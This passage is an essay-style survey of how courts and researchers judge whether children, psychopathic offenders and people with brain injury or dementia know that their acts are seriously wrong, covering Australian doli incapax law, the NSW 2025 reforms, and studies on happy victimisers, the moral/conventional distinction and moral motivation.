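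This means that knowing an act is seriously wrong depends partly on knowing who deals with it. In 1984, an English court went further and held that the prosecution need not show that a child thought her act *morally* wrong, as long as she knew it was seriously wrong. Australian courts have differed. In a 1977 case, Chief Justice Bray asked whether the child must know that the act is illegal, that ordinary people would consider it wrong, or that it is wrong by her own possibly eccentric standards. He chose the standards of ordinary, reasonable people. He thought it was not enough for a child to know that adults would disapprove, since they also disapprove of untidiness and bad manners.

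Bray's test is reasonable for a criminal court, but it does not quite measure discernment. A 13-year-old who stabs a rival may believe that honour required it and still know that most people regard stabbing as a terrible wrong. He would pass the test even though his own moral judgement was badly mistaken. Huckleberry Finn would also pass if the standard were that of the respectable adults around him, because he knew they considered it a serious wrong to help a slave escape. They were mistaken, so knowing their opinion was not the same as knowing that he was doing wrong.

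Judges have also worried about contrasting "seriously wrong" with "naughty". Justice Hamill, of the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal, thought the contrast might lead a jury to reason that because an act was more than naughty, the child must have known it was seriously wrong. Many acts fall between the two. A child might know that pushing his sister down the stairs was the naughtiest thing he had ever done without grasping how badly he could hurt her.

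Some Australian states apply a slightly different test. Queensland's criminal code requires proof that the child had the *capacity* to know that he ought not to do the act. One judge read this literally and said it was different from proving that the child actually knew, but others have treated the two tests as the same. The difference could matter for a 12-year-old who grabs a knife in the middle of a fight. He may be able to see that stabbing is wrong when he is calm. Crofts cites research suggesting that adolescents' immaturity affects their decisions more when their emotions are strong, which would explain how the boy could have the capacity and fail to use it.

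### *RP v The Queen*

*RP v The Queen* (2016), decided by the High Court of Australia, concerned a boy who, at about eleven and a half, had committed serious sexual offences against his younger brother. Nobody disputed what he had done, so the only question was whether he had known that it was seriously wrong.

The trial judge was sure that RP had known he was doing wrong. RP had used force, and his brother had been plainly distressed. RP had also tried to keep his brother quiet, and had stopped when an adult came home. The state's appeal court agreed about the first offence and, by a majority, about another a few weeks later. But all five High Court judges thought the prosecution had not proved its case, and they acquitted him of both.

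The prosecution had argued that a naughty child will hide what he is doing from his parents but usually has no reason to hide it from other children, and RP had hidden his conduct from other children. In a joint judgment, four of the judges replied that children commonly keep sexual play secret because they know it is naughty. RP had gone far beyond ordinary childish play, but that did not show he understood how far he had gone.

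The judges took a similar view of the force and the distress. RP must have known that his brother was unwilling and upset, and the judges accepted that such evidence could help to show that a child knew he was doing serious wrong. But they would not assume that a boy of his age understood that hurting a younger brother could be seriously wrong. Brothers often hurt each other, and their parents usually treat it as naughtiness. Most 11-year-olds know that they should not hurt people, but a boy could know that he was breaking the family rule against hurting his brother without seeing that this was a different sort of wrong.

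There was also reason to doubt that RP understood as much as other boys of his age. The trial judge had found that he was of very low intelligence. The only expert evidence about his abilities came from two reports, written for other purposes when he was 17 and 18. The prosecution produced no evidence of how he was doing at school at eleven and did not call his father to describe how he had grown up. The four judges thought that one detail of the offences strongly suggested that RP had seen sexual material unsuitable for a child or had been abused himself. If so, the circumstances of the act were partly evidence against his knowing that it was seriously wrong, because someone might have taught him that such conduct was normal.

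The fifth judge, Justice Gageler, gave less weight to this possibility but reached the same result. He thought the circumstances showed that RP expected some form of punishment if anyone found out. Given the reports on RP's intelligence, however, he still had a reasonable doubt about whether RP understood that he was doing something seriously wrong by normal adult standards. All five judges found that the prosecution had failed to prove that RP knew this, without finding that he did not know it.

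Other courts have treated similar conduct differently when they knew different things about the child. In *AL v The Queen*, a boy of 12 or 13 had committed offences against a much younger child, using threats and a locked door to avoid discovery. His lawyers argued that the judge should have warned the jury that inferences from such facts are weak. The New South Wales appeal court disagreed, partly because, unlike in RP's case, there was no evidence that AL had an intellectual disability. Similar behaviour can reasonably count as stronger evidence in AL's case, because a child who has trouble understanding other things is more likely to have failed to understand that his conduct was wrong.

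The standard of proof has changed little since Blackstone wrote that evidence of a child's malice should be "strong and clear beyond all doubt and contradiction". The Judicial Commission of New South Wales (NSW) uses almost the same words to summarise the law after *RP* in its guide for judges, *Proving the criminal responsibility of children*.

### The New South Wales Act of 2025

After *RP*, courts in New South Wales convicted far fewer young children. The NSW Government's *Minns Labor Government to strengthen doli incapax test* puts the conviction rate for children under 14 at 76% in 2015–16 and 16% in 2022–23. According to AAP's *Leaders urged not to mess with criminal responsibility*, a study by BOCSAR, the state's crime statistics agency, indicated that the decision had made convictions harder to obtain, which led to an independent review.

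A fall of this size shows that something changed in the courts, but it does not show which rate better reflected how many of the children knew they were doing serious wrong. Magistrates may once have convicted many children who did not know, or they may now acquit many who did, because nobody has collected the school reports.

Bellew and Loy's *Review of the operation of doli incapax in NSW* (2025) recommended legislating the presumption in a form consistent with *RP*. The New South Wales government introduced a bill in November 2025, and it became law on 3 December as the *Children (Criminal Proceedings) and Young Offenders Legislation Amendment Act 2025*. Under the new section 5, a court must presume that a child aged 10 to 13 cannot be guilty of an offence unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew the conduct was seriously wrong in a moral sense.

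Under section 5(4)(b), a court must not infer that a child knew an act was wrong "merely from the fact that the child engaged in the act". But section 5(7) allows the court to rely on the child's conduct and the surrounding circumstances if they are enough to prove knowledge. It may do so without any other evidence of the child's intellectual and moral development, or despite such evidence. One example in the Act of relevant circumstances is a child planning the offence, including by equipping himself for it or taking steps to avoid detection. If the court knows about the child's development, education and upbringing, section 5(5) requires it to take them into account.

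The government argued that clearer rules would help prosecutors and courts, and let prosecutors point to steps a child had taken to plan or conceal a crime. According to the Law Society of NSW's *Youth justice reforms* (2026), the Attorney General told Parliament that the bill followed the review's recommendation in full and kept the threshold from *RP*.

The NSW Bar Association disagreed. In its *Statement on proposed doli incapax reforms* (2025), its president, Dominic Toomey, argued that the bill changed the existing law rather than codifying it. In *RP*, the High Court had said that the prosecution must point to evidence about the child's development, which meant looking at his education and the environment in which he grew up. Section 5(7) lets a court convict without any such evidence, and Toomey thought that this focused too much on the alleged offence and too little on the child.

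The two sides relied on different parts of the case. Justice Gageler said that the extra evidence might be the circumstances or manner of the conduct, which is close to section 5(7). The joint judgment gave much more weight to the lack of evidence about RP's schooling and upbringing, and the Bar Association is right that the Act makes such evidence less important. But the Act does not change what the prosecution has to prove, so a judge who heard the same evidence about RP today could still have a reasonable doubt.

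Sections 5(4)(b) and 5(7) are compatible if the way a child does something can reveal more about what he understood than the fact that he did it. But it can be hard to separate an act from its circumstances. Suppose a 12-year-old pushes a girl over and takes her phone. The push is one of the circumstances if the police charge him with theft, but part of the offence if they charge him with robbery, which is roughly theft by force. It is equally good evidence of what he understood in either case. Lawmakers divided offences into elements to define crimes and fix penalties, so we have no reason to expect the same divisions to separate good evidence of a child's knowledge from bad.

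In an earlier case, a 12-year-old had used a jemmy, a short crowbar, to break into a fire station. His lawyers argued that these facts proved only that he had committed the offence. The judge thought they could still be evidence of what the boy knew, because bringing a jemmy took some planning and he must have realised he was not meant to be in a fire station. This is good evidence that he knew he was breaking a rule, but many children would also know they were breaking one if they climbed into a neighbour's garden to get a ball.

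The new section came into force on 1 March 2026 and applies only to proceedings that began after that date. No published ruling appears to have settled how sections 5(4)(b) and 5(7) interact. The Attorney General must review the changes after 18 months.

### Hiding from punishment

The new Act treats steps to avoid detection as possible evidence that a child knew they were doing wrong, much as the courts that condemned Blackstone's two boys did. The obvious reason is that people do not usually hide what they think is innocent. But a child who hides a broken vase may only be afraid of punishment, and may have broken it by accident.

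Concealment is good evidence of moral knowledge only if children who have that knowledge hide things much more often than children who are merely afraid. There is little reason to expect this, because fear alone is enough to make a child hide things, and a child who knows she has done something terrible may be so horrified that she runs to tell her mother.

Dogs offer a simpler example of how fear or submission can look like guilt. Many owners say their dog looks guilty when it has done something forbidden. It may lower its head, flatten its ears, avoid their eyes or slink away. Alexandra Horowitz, who studies how dogs think, tested this in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009) with 14 pet dogs and their owners. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. While the owner was away, the dog either got the treat or did not. The experimenter then told the owner, sometimes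 falsely, whether the dog had eaten it. Owners scolded dogs they thought had disobeyed and greeted the others warmly.

As a result, some owners scolded dogs that had done nothing, and others greeted dogs that had eaten the treat. This let Horowitz separate the effects of the misdeed and the scolding. The dogs showed the guilty look about as much whether or not they had eaten the treat, but they showed it more when their owners scolded them. Scolding had the greatest effect on dogs that had obeyed.

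The experiment shows that people can be confident they see guilt when they are looking at a reaction to their own anger. It does not show that dogs never feel guilty, because it tested only 14 dogs, and a dog that takes a treat from a friendly person in the room may not regard this as disobedience. It also does not explain why some dogs seem to look guilty before anyone has scolded them. Those dogs may have learned that their owner scolds them after coming home to a chewed shoe, whoever chewed it.

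A police officer or parent could make the same mistake with a child. An innocent boy may blush, look at the floor and stammer because a large adult is shouting at him. A child who runs before anyone has spoken to him is not responding to an accusation, but he may have learned to expect one. Lord Lowry thought flight was usually ambiguous because a child may run away after a naughty act as easily as after a wicked one. He made an exception for acts that are either innocent or seriously wrong, and never merely naughty. His example was a child who sells drugs on a street corner and runs when he sees a policeman. Even this child may know only that the police arrest people for selling drugs.

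A more elaborate deception can be stronger evidence of what a child knew. In *R v Sheldon*, a boy of almost 14 made up a story to lure his ten-year-old cousin to a secluded place, where he attacked her and left her unconscious. He then went back to his friends, said he had found a body, called the emergency services, and later described a stranger he claimed to have seen running away. The court took all this as a clear sign that he knew the attack was seriously wrong. He made up the first story before the attack, so this case also avoids the problem with the boys who hid only afterwards.

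Sheldon's lies show that he knew other people would regard the attack as far worse than naughtiness. That is nearly everything Chief Justice Bray's test requires, so the court had good reason for its conclusion. The lies are much weaker evidence that Sheldon himself saw anything wrong with hurting his cousin, because an adult with no moral sense who knew how other people judge violence could have told the same lies.

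A court could better judge whether a child was only afraid of being caught if it knew what he did when he had nothing to fear. If he hid the act from a friend who would never have told, he may have been ashamed of it. If he went back to help his victim although nobody had seen him, he probably cared about more than his own punishment. Courts seldom have such evidence, because others rarely learn what a child does when nobody is watching.

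The police can also ask the child whether he knew that what he did was wrong. In the Queen's Bench Division in 1996, Lord Justice Otton approved of a question that an earlier judge had suggested to the police: "Did you appreciate that what you were doing was seriously wrong?" He added that questions should not suggest the answer the child thinks the adult wants, but this one comes close to doing that. A frightened 11-year-old in a police station may say yes to almost anything, and by then he has learned from his arrest how seriously adults take what he did. Asking him why it was wrong would reveal more. If he answers "because I'd get arrested", the police learn only what he is afraid of. If he says that the old man he robbed won't dare to go out alone any more, he has noticed something that would still be true if nobody had caught him.

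## Knowing it is wrong and doing it anyway: children, psychopathy and brain injury

A four-year-old who pushes another child off a swing can usually tell an adult that pushing is wrong, but an 18-month-old who does the same thing probably doesn't know that. If similar wrongs happen both with and without moral knowledge, conduct alone can't show whether a particular wrongdoer has it. Researchers therefore need to measure moral knowledge separately from behaviour. They mostly do this by asking questions, so they also have to work out whether someone who gives the right answer understands it.

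### Children who expect the wrongdoer to be happy

In 1980, a team of psychologists asked children how a thief would feel if nobody noticed the theft. According to Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, four- and five-year-olds mostly expected the thief to be happy, while nine- to thirteen-year-olds expected fear or sadness. In 1988, Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children about a wrongdoer who, for example, pushed another child off a swing, and asked how he would feel afterwards. Of the four-year-olds, 74% thought he would feel good, compared with 40% of six-year-olds and 10% of eight-year-olds. Yet children of every age said he had done wrong. Psychologists call this pattern the "happy victimiser".

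In *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood* (2020), Nunner-Winkler and Sodian explain that the youngest children knew about sympathy, since they expected a bystander who saw the harm to feel sorry for the victim. But the children judged the wrongdoer's feelings only by whether he had got what he wanted.

This needn't be a moral mistake. A boy who steals some chocolate and gets away with it often is happy, and an adult who says so hasn't shown any ignorance of right and wrong. It is more revealing to ask children how they would feel if they had done it themselves. Jambon, Colasante and Malti (2021), in *A Longitudinal Investigation of the Happy Victimizer Tendency in Childhood*, collected the results of several studies that did this:

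| Age | "He would feel good" (1988 study) | "I would feel good" (later studies) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 74% (age 4 only) | 42–65% |
| 6 | 40% | 17–26% |
| 7 to 9 | 10% (age 8 only) | 3–6% |

Jambon and colleagues then followed 150 Canadian children from the age of four to six, asking them each year how they would feel after shoving someone or stealing. At four, most expected to feel good, but by six far fewer did. The researchers wanted to know whether happy victimisers care too little about the victim or can't shift their attention from what they gain. They found some support for both ideas. At four, children whose parents rated them as sympathetic were less likely to expect to feel good, and children who were good at controlling their impulses changed their answers faster over the next two years.

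In a 2016 experiment by Michaela Gummerum and colleagues, children aged four to seven said less often that a wrongdoer would feel happy if they had to wait before answering. A short wait can't have taught them anything about morality, so some of them must already have known something that they didn't use when they answered right away.

*Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* describes a study that asked children both whether bad behaviour was okay and how they would feel if they had done it. They heard stories about stealing chocolate, pushing someone off a swing, refusing to share a pencil and ignoring a child who had fallen over. In 99% of their answers they called the behaviour "not okay", but 42% of the feelings they expected to have in the wrongdoer's place were positive. Because nearly everyone said "not okay", that answer couldn't be used to pick out the bullies.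 The feelings children expect are more closely linked to how they behave. *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a 2024 review, cites an analysis of 42 studies, with more than 8,000 participants aged 4 to 20, which found a link between the feelings people expected after doing wrong and their antisocial behaviour.

Some adults look like happy victimisers too. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian discuss a study in which 271 students of economics and business education decided what they would do in business situations. Depending on the situation, between 31% and 49% fitted the pattern. But the researchers didn't ask the students whether they accepted the rule they were willing to break. Some may have been happy to do what they knew was wrong, while others may have made the same choice without seeing anything wrong with it.

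### Telling moral rules from other rules

A child who says that pushing is "not okay" may mean only that the teacher will be angry. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, two of the most influential psychologists of moral development, thought that small children understood all rules in roughly this way. In the 1970s, Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel devised a way to check, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes in detail. The tester tells the child about a misdeed, such as hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks questions like these:

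1. Is it wrong?
2. Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
4. Why is it wrong?

By age four, most children say that hitting would be wrong anywhere, whatever the teacher said, because it hurts. They think wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Turiel called the rule against hitting moral and the rule against pyjamas conventional. His results were strong evidence that Piaget and Kohlberg had underestimated small children.

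A child who passes this test has done more than repeat a rule, because she has had to decide whether it would still hold without the authority behind it. But the test shows only that her judgement is moral rather than conventional, not that it is correct. Someone who thinks heresy would be wicked even if the king permitted it is also making a moral judgement, and he could go on to become a persecutor. The test can therefore show that a person engages in moral categorisation, but it is evidence of discernment only because the stories use clear cases, such as unprovoked hitting, where everybody agrees on the right answer.

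The features that Turiel grouped together can also occur separately. Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that pinching is wrong because it hurts, but is probably less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Boxers can give each other permission to punch. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people objected to a dinner guest who spat in his water glass, even if the host didn't mind, and concluded that disgust can make a rule seem independent of authority. When another team repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting had a bad effect on anyone, 71% said it did. So Turiel may have been right that such judgements are about harm, but adults don't agree on what counts as harm.

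### Psychopathic offenders take the test

Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Researchers who study offenders usually measure it with psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which a clinician completes from interviews and records. People with high scores can often reason normally and describe society's rules, so they seem to be good examples of wrongdoers who know that what they do is wrong and don't care.

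In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tried to find out whether psychopathic offenders understand that what they do is wrong. He gave a version of Turiel's test to 10 psychopathic offenders and 10 other offenders, all of whom had faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic ones treated moral and conventional rules alike. If the test worked as intended, men who had committed similar crimes differed in how well they understood why those crimes were wrong.

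However, the psychopathic offenders failed in an unexpected way. These men tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, no matter who allowed it, whereas someone who thinks all rules are mere conventions should say that hitting is fine if the person in charge allows it. Blair suggested that they were trying to seem reformed, in the hope of early release. Levy mentions another reading, that psychopathic people regard every rule as a moral one.

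Blair also found that the psychopathic offenders were less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong. A wish to impress explains this less well, because talking about the victim would have made a better impression. But each group had only ten men, so a few unusual ones could have greatly affected the results.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told 109 offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to say which. Offenders therefore had nothing to gain by condemning every act. An offender's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he did on the task. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people "cannot know what is morally wrong".

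Levy objects that Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked offenders what most people think, whereas Blair asked offenders what they themselves thought. Aharoni and colleagues also made the task easier by telling the offenders how many acts to pick. Levy notes that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in their answers, and that those who scored highly on the emotional part of the checklist did somewhat worse.

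Levy is right that the offenders could have succeeded without believing the answers they gave. But his criticism doesn't restore Blair's conclusion, which still rests on a very small group of men who may not have answered sincerely. Together, the two studies make it likely that many psychopathic offenders know which rules other people consider moral and which they don't. The studies don't settle whether the offenders would make the same distinction themselves.

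### Trolley problems and larger samples

Other researchers have used moral dilemmas. In a famous pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody intervenes. In the first dilemma, somebody can flip a switch to send the trolley towards one person, and in the second, somebody can push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man.

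Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), gave 21 dilemmas of this sort to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance than with their own hands, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers took this to show that psychopathic people understand right and wrong but don't care about it.

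The title claims more than the evidence supports. With groups of 14 and 35, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you do it?", so some men may have been predicting their own behaviour rather than judging whether it was right. Thoughtful people disagree about many of these dilemmas, so we learn little about a man's discernment when he answers them as others do.

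The difference between judging an act and choosing it may matter a good deal. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* that French university students' psychopathic traits were related to what they said they would do, but not to what they thought was acceptable.

The best way to deal with small samples is to combine them. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, and others tested moral reasoning by asking participants to choose the best reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's wife. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral answers was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22. This means that if we picked two participants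 at random, the more psychopathic one would have given the more unusual answers only about 54% of the time.

Even this small correlation is hard to interpret. It was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which may mean that researchers were less likely to publish studies that found no correlation. For reasoning tasks alone it was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. For dilemmas it was 0.16, but Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as the unusual answer. Utilitarians, who think we should do whatever has the best consequences, would often call that answer correct. Marshall and colleagues also left out studies that used Turiel's test, so we can't use their results to judge whether Blair was right.

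Psychopathy is more clearly related to what people say matters in a moral decision. In a smaller analysis, Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to preventing harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions* (Gay, Vitacco and colleagues, 2018) found a similar lack of concern in the more psychopathic participants among 121 students and 205 other adults, but no sign that they were worse at moral judgement.

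More recent work suggests that trolley problems may have hidden part of the difference between psychopathic people's moral judgements and other people's. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge may care a lot about the five people on the track or very little about the rule against killing, and we can't tell which from the usual dilemmas. Researchers can separate the two by varying whether an act does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of studies that use this method, reports that highly psychopathic people are consistently less sensitive to moral rules. This is evidence that their judgements really do differ, although people can give a rule less weight than others do and still know what it is.

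Any gaps in moral understanding may also be greater for some kinds of harm than for others. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathy was more closely related to judgements about frightening people than to judgements about injuring them. A man might understand why he shouldn't break a neighbour's arm but see little wrong with making her afraid to leave the house.

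An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes young offenders whose moral reasoning was unusual in more ways than that of adults with psychopathic traits. It suggests that moral reasoning may improve with age, or that adults may be better at making a good impression. If the second explanation is right, studies that rely on what adults say may overestimate their moral understanding.

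### Damage to the frontal lobes in infancy and adulthood

Researchers can also compare people whose brains were injured before they learned right from wrong with people who suffered similar damage afterwards. Much of this research concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead.

One of the best-known adult patients, whom researchers call EVR, had a tumour removed from this area at 35. He had been a successful accountant, but after the operation he lost his job and savings, and two marriages failed. He remained highly intelligent. When Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested him in 1991, he did at least as well as other people at reasoning about Kohlberg's moral dilemmas and predicting the consequences of social behaviour.

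In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults, aged 20 and 23, who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. One had been run over by a vehicle, and the other had had a tumour removed. Both had grown up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole, attacked people and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on moral dilemmas, where they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment.

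All three patients behaved much worse than their intelligence and upbringing would lead us to expect, and only EVR had normal moral knowledge. But EVR was mostly unreliable and imprudent, whereas the two younger patients seriously harmed other people. This difference may partly reflect the difference in their moral knowledge.

A later study, by Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues in 2014, included more patients and used a simpler test. It asked people about breaking moral rules or hurting others for their own benefit. Those with prefrontal damage from childhood were more likely than healthy people to approve, while those whose damage had occurred in adulthood rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did. Psychopathic participants answered like the people with early damage, which counts against Cima and colleagues' view that psychopathic people make normal moral judgements. Cima and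 colleagues note, however, that people with adult damage are unusually willing to approve of harming one person by hand to save several.

*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites this research to support the idea that the prefrontal cortex helps children acquire moral knowledge. On this view, an adult who suffers damage there can keep much of the moral knowledge he learned as a child, just as someone who goes deaf at 40 can still speak, but a child with the same damage may never learn it properly.

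This is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from striking individual cases. For example, *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a single 14-year-old born with an abnormality in this area. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that the effects of early damage sometimes become apparent only years later. Doctors are also more likely to write about a child who grows up to steal than about one who recovers.

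### Dementia and late-life offending

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, often when people are in their fifties. It can change behaviour before it affects memory, so someone who has been honest all her life may begin to shoplift. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* reports that between 37% and 57% of people with frontotemporal dementia develop criminal behaviour, compared with 5% to 12% of people with Alzheimer's disease. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, a study of 220 Swedish patients, also found more crime among those with frontotemporal dementia.

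The offences of people with Alzheimer's often result from confusion, such as forgetting to pay a bill. A woman with Alzheimer's who leaves a shop with an unpaid-for bottle of wine in her bag may have forgotten that it was there. A woman with frontotemporal dementia who did the same would look no different on the shop's security camera, but she may have known that she was stealing.

Many people with frontotemporal dementia can say that what they did was wrong. Mario Mendez and colleagues studied 28 patients in 2005, 16 of whom had done things such as stealing, driving away after an accident or making unwanted sexual advances. When interviewed, these 16 patients knew that their behaviour was wrong but said they couldn't stop themselves. They said they felt remorse, but did nothing about it and didn't seem concerned about the consequences. *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*,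 a 2024 case report, also notes that some patients understand their actions and admit wrongdoing but cannot control their behaviour.

These admissions are more convincing than a psychopathic offender's, because the patients had lived ordinary moral lives for decades. It would be strange if a man who sincerely said at 50 that stealing was wrong meant nothing by the same words at 60. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 26 people with frontotemporal dementia still knew moral norms and could judge harm at a distance. They had trouble with quick, emotional moral judgements, unlike the 26 people with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people in the comparison groups.

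Still, dementia can damage concepts as well as self-control. Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, found that patients' knowledge of the consequences of social behaviour can be impaired separately from their knowledge of what it means. A patient might know that people will be angry if he mocks a guest's accent, but no longer understand why this is cruel. Another might be able to explain what cruelty is, but not foresee that anyone will mind the mockery.

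### Whether moral judgement must motivate

Suppose a man says that robbing pensioners is wrong, robs one, and feels no reluctance before or regret afterwards. He might know that it is wrong and not care, or he might mean only that other people call it wrong. Internalist philosophers favour the second description because they think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is motivated, at least a little, not to do it. Externalists think that a moral judgement motivates someone only if he also has a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

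Internalists can accept that people knowingly do wrong. The purse thief may feel some reluctance to steal but want the money more. Internalists need a special explanation only for someone who feels no reluctance at all. R. M. Hare suggested that such a person uses moral words in inverted commas, so that "robbery is wrong" means something like "robbery is what people call wrong".

This view has some plausibility. If a friend told us that eating meat was terribly wrong, then ordered a steak every evening without any discomfort, we would begin to wonder what she meant. People's motives also tend to change when their moral judgements do. Someone who becomes convinced that she ought to give more to charity usually feels some pull towards doing so. If moral judgements had no necessary connection with motivation, we would need to explain why this happens.

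Externalists say that people's motives usually follow their opinions about what is right because most people want to do what is right, just as a keen gardener's plans follow her opinions about the weather. Someone without that desire could hold the same opinions and feel no motivation to act on them. Externalists can also point to people in deep depression, who may be sure that they ought to phone a grieving friend yet have no motivation to do it.

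Adina Roskies, a philosopher and neuroscientist, argued in 2003 that people like EVR, whose prefrontal damage occurred in adulthood, are "walking counterexamples" to internalism, because they seem to make ordinary moral judgements but are no longer moved by them. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that it was unclear whether these patients sincerely made such judgements outside the laboratory, or whether they had lost all moral motivation. EVR's case is not decisive, because he had trouble with decisions of all kinds, including many unrelated to morality.

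Many internalists now defend a weaker claim, that moral judgements motivate people unless illness or irrationality interferes. This fits depression and dementia better. But it makes it harder to infer from a wrongdoer's indifference that he hasn't made a moral judgement, because we would first have to rule out illness and irrationality.

Kennett and Fine also argued, on the basis of Blair's results, that psychopathic people "do not mean what the rest of us mean" by moral terms. If so, an unmoved psychopathic offender doesn't count against internalism, because he hasn't made a moral judgement. But Aharoni and colleagues' results make it less clear that Blair was right. The philosopher Victor Kumar takes the middle position that psychopathic people have an incomplete grasp of moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments". This fits the evidence reasonably well, since most studies have found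 differences that are modest or limited to certain kinds of wrong.

The argument can easily become circular. If our only reason for thinking that an offender doesn't really judge robbery to be wrong is that he feels no reluctance to rob, then no offender could count against internalism. But an externalist can't show that the offender knows robbery is wrong just by pointing out that he says so. Both sides need evidence of what he understands that doesn't depend on whether that understanding motivates him.

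Levy doubts that psychopathic people believe the moral judgements they voice, but not because they fail to act on them. He predicts that they would deny that certain moral rules apply to them if they were asked in the right way and had nothing to gain by looking good. This is a better argument than an appeal to their indifference, because the prediction could turn out to be false. Aharoni and colleagues' experiment couldn't test it, since the offenders were never free to say that they disagreed with everyone else.

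Philosophers who disagree about whether psychopathic offenders are morally responsible often agree that these offenders know their acts are forbidden. Levy, Kennett and Fine think that knowledge isn't enough for moral responsibility, because someone who sees murder as no different in kind from double-parking doesn't understand what is wrong with murder. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols reply that we also blame and punish people for breaking merely conventional rules. They may be right about punishment, but knowing only that parking is illegal on a certain street doesn't show that a motorist can tell right from wrong.

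### Reciting a rule and understanding its reason

Levy thinks psychopathic people pass moral tests by learning which acts others condemn, without appreciating that another person's distress is a reason not to cause it. Similarly, a man born without a sense of smell can learn from a book that lilies are fragrant and most tulips aren't. He could answer questions about every flower in the book, but he would have to ask how a flower that wasn't in it smelled.

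Such a person could recite "don't push people" but might not know what to do when the rule had an exception. A child who understands that pushing is wrong because it hurts can also see that she may push her friend out of the way of a bicycle. Questions about exceptions would therefore be a fairer test, especially for people with dementia, who may remember a rule long after forgetting the reason for it.

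But feeling someone's distress may not be the only way to understand why hurting her is wrong. A chemist with no sense of smell could analyse an unfamiliar flower and correctly predict that other people would find it fragrant. Vargas and Nichols think that psychopathic people may likewise gain moral knowledge in other ways. Many wrongs, such as secretly reading someone's diary, need not cause distress, so everyone must understand those wrongs in some other way.

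Levy also argues that psychopathic people have difficulty imagining their own past and future, and so can't fully understand what it is to be a person with plans and memories. Such an offender might know that killing is wrong but only partly understand what he takes from his victim. If Levy is right, the offender understands the wrong less fully and is perhaps less to blame for it. This doesn't show that he can't tell right from wrong, since four-year-olds also have a hazy idea of the future and can still see that hitting is wrong.

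Someone can also understand the reason for a rule well and not care about it. A confidence trickster who targets lonely widows may know exactly how betrayal feels, and may have chosen them because he understands what they hope for. Happy victimisers are a little like him. Many four-year-olds can explain that pushing is wrong because it hurts the other child, but still expect to enjoy the swing they get by pushing.
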